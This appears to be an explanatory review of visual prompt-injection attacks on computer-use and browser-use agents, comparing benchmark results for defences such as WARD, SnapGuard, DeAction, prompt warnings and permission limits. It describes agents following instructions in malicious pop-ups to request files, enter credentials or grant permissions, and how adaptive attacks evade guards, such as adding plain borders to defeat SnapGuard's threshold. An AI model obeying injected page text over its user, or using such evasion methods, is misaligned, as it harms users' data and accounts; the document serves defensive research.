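Guards that inspect each page or check each action can stop nearly all of VPI-Bench's pop-up attacks. Warnings added to the agent's instructions do very little. But the attack text in VPI-Bench states its harmful aim openly, and the same guards mostly failed when a pop-up looked like an ordinary notice.

### Anthropic's built-in protections

The computer-use agents followed the instructions in fewer pop-ups than the browser-use agents. *VPI-Bench* attributes the difference to Anthropic, which trained its models to resist prompt injection and added a further layer of defence around them. The browser-use agents had no comparable layer.

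This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the two kinds of agent faced different test cases and received different inputs. The experiment also included no run with Anthropic's protections switched off, so it doesn't show how the same agent would have behaved without them.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model tested as both a computer-use and a browser-use agent. Any resistance Anthropic trained into it should apply in both settings, yet as a browser-use agent it attempted the injected task in every pop-up run. Training alone therefore can't explain the gap between the two groups, unless it takes effect only in the computer-use setting.

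On Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 did worse as a computer-use agent, attempting 59.0% of the attacks compared with about 23% as a browser-use agent. The 23% figure may reflect a counting error, so it deserves little weight. But the two rates on email were close, so any benefit from the protections seems confined to pop-ups. A fair test would run one model on the same pages and inputs, with and without the protections.

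### Warnings in the system prompt

VPI-Bench also tests a system-prompt defence, a sentence added to the agent's standing instructions that tells it to watch for prompt injection. This adds almost no overhead. The tests covered Sonnet 3.7 as both a computer-use and a browser-use agent, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as browser-use agents. The attempted and success rates fell for some combinations of agent and platform and rose for others, with no significant effect overall.

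*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as VPI-Bench, reports attack success rates for two of these agents. For Sonnet 3.7 as a computer-use agent, the warning cut the rate on BBC News from 16.7% to 5.6% but raised it on Amazon from 31.7% to 42.2%. The average across the five platforms fell only from 33.7% to 33.0%. For the browser-use agent, the average fell from 77.0% to 75.0%. The paper calls that agent's model Gemini 2.0 Pro, but the undefended figures match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in VPI-Bench.

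The revised version of VPI-Bench contains a longer warning, which tells the agent to disobey any on-screen instruction that does not fit the user's original intent. But the agent still has to decide what fits, and an attacker can present the injected task as a step the user needs. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) reports this problem with GPT-4o, which would reason that a pop-up was a legitimate link and click on it even after an explicit instruction to ignore pop-ups. The instruction reduced successful pop-up attacks by only 7.6% in relative terms.

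### How the later defences work

WARD is a guard model that inspects each page while the agent is working out its next action. It uses the user's task, the screenshot and text from the page's code to label the page as malicious or benign, and to identify where any injected text is and what the attacker wants. Its two versions run quickly because they have only 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. On VPI-Bench pages they took about 2.4 seconds per step, while the agents took 5.4 to 7.4 seconds, so the guard added no delay.

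WARD's training has three stages:

1. The model learns from about 177,000 labelled examples. Roughly half are benign, and many of these contain a harmless notice in the same kind of place where an attack would appear.
2. It learns from pages whose text also tries to mislead the guard itself.
3. Another model searches for attacks that the guard misses, and the guard trains on those.

In its developers' tests, WARD flagged every VPI-Bench page and reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all five platforms for both kinds of agent. On 802 harmless tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of steps on average.

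SnapGuard works from the screenshot alone and needs no language model. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, noticed that pages with injected content tend to have less varied visual detail than ordinary pages. The software measures how sharply brightness changes at each point in the image, a quantity called the gradient, and calculates how much the size of the gradient varies:

Score = mean(g²) − mean(g)²

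Here, g is the size of the gradient at a point. SnapGuard treats a score below 4,450 as suspicious. Du and colleagues chose this threshold so that this check would flag at most 5% of benign images. SnapGuard also extracts the text from the screenshot twice, the second time with near-white areas inverted to expose faint lettering. It then searches the extracted text for phrases that push the reader to act, such as requests for a password.

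SnapGuard detected 82% of VPI-Bench's browser-use pages and 81% of its computer-use pages. Its false-alarm rate averaged 9% but was 14% on benign screenshots, which are the input these agents use. If each step had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task would have a 78% chance of at least one. Errors probably cluster on particular pages, which would lower that figure, but false alarms would still interrupt many tasks.

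In the same tests, GPT-4o detected 89% and 93% of the VPI-Bench pages when asked only to inspect them, with no false alarms. It took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for SnapGuard. As a browser-use agent, GPT-4o had tried to carry out most of the attacks. It could evidently recognise most of them when that was its only task, which is a good reason to keep the guard separate from the agent.

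*When Actions Go Off-Task* introduces DeAction, a defence that reviews each action before the agent takes it. A language model first quickly checks whether the action is clearly a normal step in the user's task. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and judges whether they serve the user. If DeAction rejects the action, it explains the problem to the agent and asks for a different one, up to three times.

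In tests on high-risk RedTeamCUA tasks, the DeAction guard cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Sonnet 4.5 also completed 76% of the users' tasks under attack, up from 44%, because the guard steered it back to the task. DeAction accounted for about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step. The developers did not test attacks designed to evade DeAction, and they found that well-disguised instructions could mislead it.

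In-context defence, like a warning, changes only the prompt, but it uses worked examples to show the agent what to do. Yang and colleagues added a few, each with a screenshot, a user task and a model answer. The answer first lists anything risky or distracting on the screen, then chooses an action. The defence worked less well when the agent planned first and looked for risks afterwards. Some examples contain no attack, so that the agent doesn't treat everything as suspicious.

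With GPT-4o, this defence reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%. But the researchers had tailored their examples to the attacks in the test, so the result is weak evidence that the defence would stop unfamiliar ones.

### VPI-Bench's pop-ups with defences in place

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Utah compared these defences in a November 2026 study that introduced the AdaptiveVPI benchmark. They first reran VPI-Bench's pop-ups with Qwen3-VL-8B, both undefended and with each defence. The table gives their results in percent. For the computer-use agent, they gave the model one screenshot of each of 234 pop-up pages and recorded only its first click. On 52 of those pages, clicking a button once would request a file.

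| Defence | Browser-use: attempted | Browser-use: completed | Computer-use: clicked in pop-up | Computer-use: requested file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 82.7 |
| VPI-Bench warning | 97.1 | 35.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| In-context defence | 98.2 | 36.3 | 53.4 | 0 |
| SnapGuard | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| DeAction | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 32.7 |
| WARD (2 billion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The undefended browser-use agent had a low completion rate because it began injected tasks with several steps but seldom finished them. A low completion rate under a weak defence therefore doesn't mean that the defence worked.

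WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction stopped every browser-use attack before the agent took a step towards it. Only WARD did the same for the computer-use agent. SnapGuard let through 9 of the 52 file requests, and DeAction 17. The warnings from VPI-Bench and two other studies made almost no difference to the browser-use agent and reduced file requests modestly, to between 67% and 69%.

The zero for in-context defence is less impressive than it looks, because the agent still clicked inside 18 of the pop-ups on those 52 pages. Each time, it missed the button that requested the file.

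### Pop-ups that look harmless

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then built 360 pages of their own, using ten websites and three common kinds of notice: human-verification checks, sign-in prompts and permission requests. Each notice's text looks routine, and the screen does not show the harmful destination behind its button. An attack counts as successful if the agent requests a file, types into the attacker's sign-in form or grants the attacker a permission before the defence intervenes.

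The study tested 11 defences for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents, including those in the table below. It tested them first against fixed pages and then against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the page to get past it. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Defence | Browser-use: fixed | Browser-use: adaptive | Computer-use: fixed | Computer-use: adaptive |
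|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| VPI-Bench warning | 89.4 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| In-context defence | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| WARD (2 billion) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |

Averaged across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. The fixed pages had already succeeded in 81% of browser-use runs and 78% of computer-use runs against the same defences, so adaptation added only about 11 and 14 percentage points. Most defences failed as soon as the text stopped looking harmful. WARD stopped every VPI-Bench pop-up but almost none of the new ones.

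Adapting the attacks mattered most against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard's early success came almost entirely from its check on visual detail and had little to do with the text of the pop-ups. Plain borders around the browser-use screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold. For the computer-use agent, SnapGuard usually raised the alarm only after the agent had reached the attacker's next page. This was soon enough to prevent a sign-in but too late when the first click had already requested a file.

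DeAction did best when the requested action was clearly unrelated to the user's task. Under adaptive attack, it limited the attack success rate against the browser-use agent to 43.3% on pages that asked for a permission. In-context defence did best on sign-in pages, where the attack success rate against the computer-use agent was 46.7%, because its examples showed an agent refusing to enter a password.

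These results probably understate what DeAction can do. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues replaced its original guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B and ended each run at the first blocked action, so the agent could not correct itself. The agents were also weak by current standards. Pages adapted to Qwen3-VL-8B worked well against two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, but these models had only 12 billion and 30 billion parameters. Some adaptive visual attacks do work against frontier models. *Repeat-After-Me*, a Meta study by Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), reports a success rate above 47% against GPT-5.5.

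The attacker had at most ten tries per page, so a more persistent one might succeed more often. But the scoring counted any text typed into the sign-in form as a success, even if it wasn't a real password, so some of the recorded successes might have done no damage.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard that flags every page would stop every attack, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran each defence 60 times per agent on benign pages, half of them with an ordinary cookie banner. The detectors, including WARD and SnapGuard, raised no false alarms. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of the browser-use runs and 5 of the computer-use runs.

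The original DeAction, which used a much stronger guard model, caused less disruption. Sonnet 4.5's success rate on harmless OSWorld tasks fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%, and the other two agents completed slightly more tasks. So checking actions seems to need a capable model, which makes it slower and more expensive than inspecting pages with WARD.

Retraining a guard can also reduce missed attacks while increasing false alarms. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained WARD on their own attack pages, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell to 0%, but the share of harmless pop-ups that it flagged rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and to 76.7% for browser-use agents. WARD had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, since it also flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones on VPI-Bench's pages, where it had previously flagged none.

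Retraining on a set with plenty of harmless pop-ups, like WARD's original one, might have reduced this problem but would not remove it, because a real sign-in prompt and a fake one can look identical. They differ in where the button leads, which a screenshot doesn't show. WARD also receives text from the page's code, but its developers describe keeping only the text and the names of the page's elements, which would leave out link addresses. A guard that checked the destination would have better evidence for telling real prompts from fake ones.

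### Limiting what the agent can do

*VPI-Bench* ends by proposing defences that it does not test. It recommends independent checks on the agent's intended actions, limits on its permissions, sandboxing and monitoring. It also suggests that operating systems should distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so that they can require confirmation before an agent deletes a file, or block the deletion.

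DeAction is good evidence for the first proposal, at least against fixed attacks. There is much less evidence for the others. *The Perception Gap*, a 2026 survey of defences for computer-use agents, still classes access control and formal rules for an agent's actions as emerging approaches. It concludes that no published defence fully addresses deceptive interfaces.

Unlike detection, these measures can work even when the agent is completely deceived. In all ten VPI-Bench browser-use cases where the user wants an email summary, the attacker needs the agent to send or delete an email. An agent with read-only access to the inbox could do neither, but it could still write the summary.

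Limiting the agent's permissions helps less when the user wants it to reply to emails, because it must then be able to send them. Allowing it to email only people who have already written to the user wouldn't be enough, because the attacker is one of them. Denying it access to private documents would protect those documents, but would also prevent it from answering legitimate questions about them.

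A sandbox protects private documents only if the user keeps them out of it, and it can't protect an online account that the agent has logged in to. VPI-Bench's computer-use agents ran in an isolated container, which protected the host machine but not the mock files inside the container.

Rules restricting an agent's actions would also need careful design. A ban on deleting files would block the second half of many VPI-Bench attacks, but by then the agent would already have sent the document to the attacker. Asking the user to confirm before data leaves the computer would be more useful, if the user reads the request. OpenAI's Operator already asks for confirmation, but most of its advantage in RedTeamCUA disappeared when the simulated user approved everything.

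Laboratories also add their own safeguards. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 much less successful. This is better evidence that a protective layer helps than VPI-Bench's comparison, because Anthropic tested the same model with and without the improvements.
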